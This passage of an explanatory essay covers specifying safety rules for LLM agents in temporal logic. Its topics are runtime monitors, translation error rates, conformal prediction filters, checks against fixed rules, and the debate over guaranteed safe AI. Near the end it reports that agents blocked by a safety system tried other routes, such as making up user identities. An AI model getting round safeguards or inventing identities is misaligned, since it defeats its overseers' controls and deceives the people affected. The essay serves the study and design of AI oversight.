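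The informal wording isn't always equivalent to the formula. One rule reads "Whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears". Its formula uses the strong until, which requires a circle to eventually follow, as the precise version states. A judge who takes "until" in its weak sense, as people often do, would accept a log in which neither a fox nor a circle ever follows the square, and this would count as a mistake under the answer key.

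#### Acting before the violation

The same study tested monitors that intervene. At each step, the system samples continuations of the agent's behaviour and estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the chance is too high, the system chooses the best of five new outputs, adds a reminder of the rule to the agent's prompt, or hands the step to a version of the model instructed only to obey the rules. In every combination of agent and setting, at least one of these methods reduced violations without much loss in the agent's main task. The reminder contains the rewritten formula in English, so a mistranslated rule would appear in the agent's instructions as well as in the monitor.

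### What is known about translation errors for agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. Its main evidence is that language models translate few descriptions correctly on one benchmark, Planetarium, which it cites by way of another survey. GPT-4o without examples got 24.8% right, and the best specially trained model got 34.2%. Planetarium asks models to write planning problems, each with a list of objects, a starting situation and a goal, so an error could be a box in the wrong place rather than a misread safety rule. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low", the bottom of its scale.

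For LTL, the survey gives a range of 44.4% (16 of 36 sentences) to 86.11% (31 of 36), from the original test of nl2spec. The higher figure includes corrections by users. The survey warns against comparing these figures with the planning ones. When three of the survey's authors later checked their selection, they judged the nl2spec paper and two similar ones to be outside the survey's scope because no agent is involved, but they kept them in.

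So these figures don't measure how often models mistranslate safety rules for agents. The survey warns that a clean result from a wrong formula gives false assurance, and that warning doesn't depend on the figures.

One of the survey's examples shows how easily formalization can turn a rule into a different kind of rule. The survey mentions "authentication must precede data access" as a constraint on the order of events, but its background section formalizes the relation between the two as an invariant, G(¬auth → ¬access). If a login expires, the invariant blocks further access, but a plain precedence rule would let the agent continue.

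### What each remedy catches

| Remedy | Catches | Lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menu of patterns | Malformed formulas, a missing "always" | The wrong pattern, such as response for precedence |
| Clarifying questions | Missing numbers, ambiguous words | Correct answers that the model then formalizes wrongly |
| Example traces | Differences between candidate formulas | Errors that no example exposes |
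| Repeated sampling | Translations that change from one attempt to the next | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Conformal prediction | Uncertain choices, up to a chosen error rate | Confident mistakes on unfamiliar sentences |
| Fixed safety rules | Formulas that permit what a rule forbids | Mistakes in the fixed rule |

The first three remedies need someone who knows what the rule is for. The others promise to reduce that work.

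Conformal prediction converts a rough confidence score into an error rate. It uses examples with known answers to set a threshold so that the answers scoring above it include the right one in, say, 99% of cases. The same rate then holds for new examples, provided they come from the same source.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang et al., 2025) applies this to one symbol of a formula at a time. A model proposes the next operator or proposition several times, and the system uses how often each option appears as the model's confidence in it. If only one option passes the threshold, the system adds it to the formula. If several pass, a second model produces its own set, and the system keeps the options that appear in both. If more than one remains, the user chooses. For example, the method reached a 99% success rate on robot instructions with a user intervention rate of 0.378%. Using the second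 model before asking the user reduced the share of formulas that needed the user at least once, from 36.5% to 4% in one comparison.

At 99% per formula, a rulebook of 20 independent rules would be completely correct about 82% of the time, far better than 2.4%. But the guarantee covers only sentences like those used for calibration. A typical one is an instruction for a robot to pick up a red box and put it in storage, which states a goal, while a company's rules about approvals and exceptions come from a different source. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that the method still performed well on unfamiliar kinds of instruction, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The method also relies on the user to recognize the right operator, but people in experiments often approved specifications that were too weak.

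*SCP-NL2TL* describes a filter that decides whether to accept a finished formula. It combines the back-translation into English with a second signal, how much repeated translations of the same sentence agree. Conformal calibration then limits the share of all sentences for which the filter accepts a wrong formula. The error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than this limit. With a limit of 5%, a filter that accepts formulas for only a fifth of the sentences could be wrong about a quarter of those it accepts.

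Agreement between samples and back-translation were both weak signals of error in GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic, which can express deadlines. Agreement ranked a random wrong formula as more suspicious than a random correct one 65.5% of the time, and back-translation did so 63.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Both reached about 87% on a spatial logic with a different translator, so the weakness may come from the model or the test set as much as from timed formulas. Agreement between samples also cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, such as misreading "within" the same way each time.

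Withholding a doubtful formula is also safer when it states a goal than when it states a prohibition, because a robot without a goal stands still, whereas an agent keeps acting when a prohibition is missing. If the filter rejects the approval formula, the agent should stop paying invoices until a person has written the rule.

#### Checking against a fixed rule

Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, check each translated instruction against a safety rule already written as a formula. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, accepts a translation only if every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the rule. Otherwise, one model explains a counterexample and another revises the formula. On 50 driving instructions, 98% of the first drafts failed this check. None of the final formulas failed, because the system only outputs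 formulas that pass, and it produced no output for 14 instructions. Li and colleagues found that 88% of the outputs kept the meaning of the instruction.

The method assumes that the fixed rule is correct, and the one in the paper isn't. With shorter names for its propositions, the printed rule reads:

G((ahead ∨ right) → (right → ahead → left)) → G(kilometre ∧ arrived)

A parked car never goes straight or turns, so everything before the last arrow holds vacuously. The rule then requires the car to be going straight for a kilometre and arriving at its destination in every state. A parked car violates this rule, which could explain why nearly all the first drafts failed. The final formula in the paper's worked example also violates the printed rule, so the software may have used a different version.

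The same example shows what repeated revision can do to an instruction. The driver should first go straight for 200 metres. The repaired formula contains

F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m

which says that the car will go straight for 200 metres at some point or never will. This is always true, so that part of the instruction has disappeared. A contradictory formula would get past the check even more easily, since it accepts no traces and therefore none that break the rule.

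#### Testing rules on bad logs

Old logs of acceptable behaviour are a cheap test for rules that are too strong, because any alarm on them is false. They can't reveal a rule that is too weak. For that, someone has to write logs that ought to trigger an alarm, and the right ones depend on the kind of rule:

- For an invariant, a single forbidden state is enough, plus one log for each exception.
- For a precedence rule, one log should contain a payment before any approval, and another should contain a second payment that reuses an old approval.
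- For a deadline, one payment should come just in time and one just too late.

Vacuity checks complement these tests, since they can find rules that nothing in the agent's ordinary work ever triggers.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for formal rules. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or another certificate that people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations somebody tried. A runtime monitor is a more modest version of the idea. It needs no world model because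 it checks what the agent does, but it can't guarantee anything about what the agent will do next.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and that the most serious physical threats are too complex to model well enough. Defenders reply that the guarantee explicitly holds only relative to the model, and that a model can make cautious assumptions where knowledge is missing. The objection is strongest for biology and weakest for office software, where a bank's records show exactly which payments an agent made. Even there, some propositions need judgment, such as whether an agent followed the customer service rule, suggested by Alamdari and colleagues, that it must "warmly greet" the customer.

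The safety specification is open to a similar objection. Alamdari and colleagues warn of the "Formalism Trap", in which a formula fails to capture the social concept behind it, and add that choosing what to encode also means choosing whose interests count. A defender can fairly reply that oversight doesn't need a formula for "harm". A list of narrow rules about payments, passwords and deletions would already prevent a lot of damage, and anyone can inspect it, unlike the habits a model picked up in training. But people and models have been getting narrow rules wrong throughout the experiments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends treating specifications like software, with version control, tests and peer review.

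Another criticism is that enforcing the rules may not get agents to complete tasks safely, even if every formula is faithful. The survey describes an experiment with two small open models on customer-service tasks, where a safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. The survey calls this gap the "verifier tax". When blocked, the agents tried other routes, such as making up user identities. The survey notes that nobody has replicated the exact figures.

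Instead of blocking forbidden actions, Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model towards a permitted action while it is still writing its next step. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the formal rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its score on the tasks themselves rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. That is encouraging, but the 100% only measures compliance with the formal rules, so the agent could still break the policy if a rule was mistranslated.

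Even if model judges keep improving, formulas may still be useful because a monitor applies one reading of each rule, which people can examine and correct. A judge that reads the policy in English needs no translation, but it can still misread a sentence, and it may read it differently in each log. A company can also use both, since they tend to fail for different reasons, the monitor because of its formula and the judge because of long logs and many rules. If a judge reports a violation and the monitor doesn't, the formula may be too weak, and a person should look at that log first.
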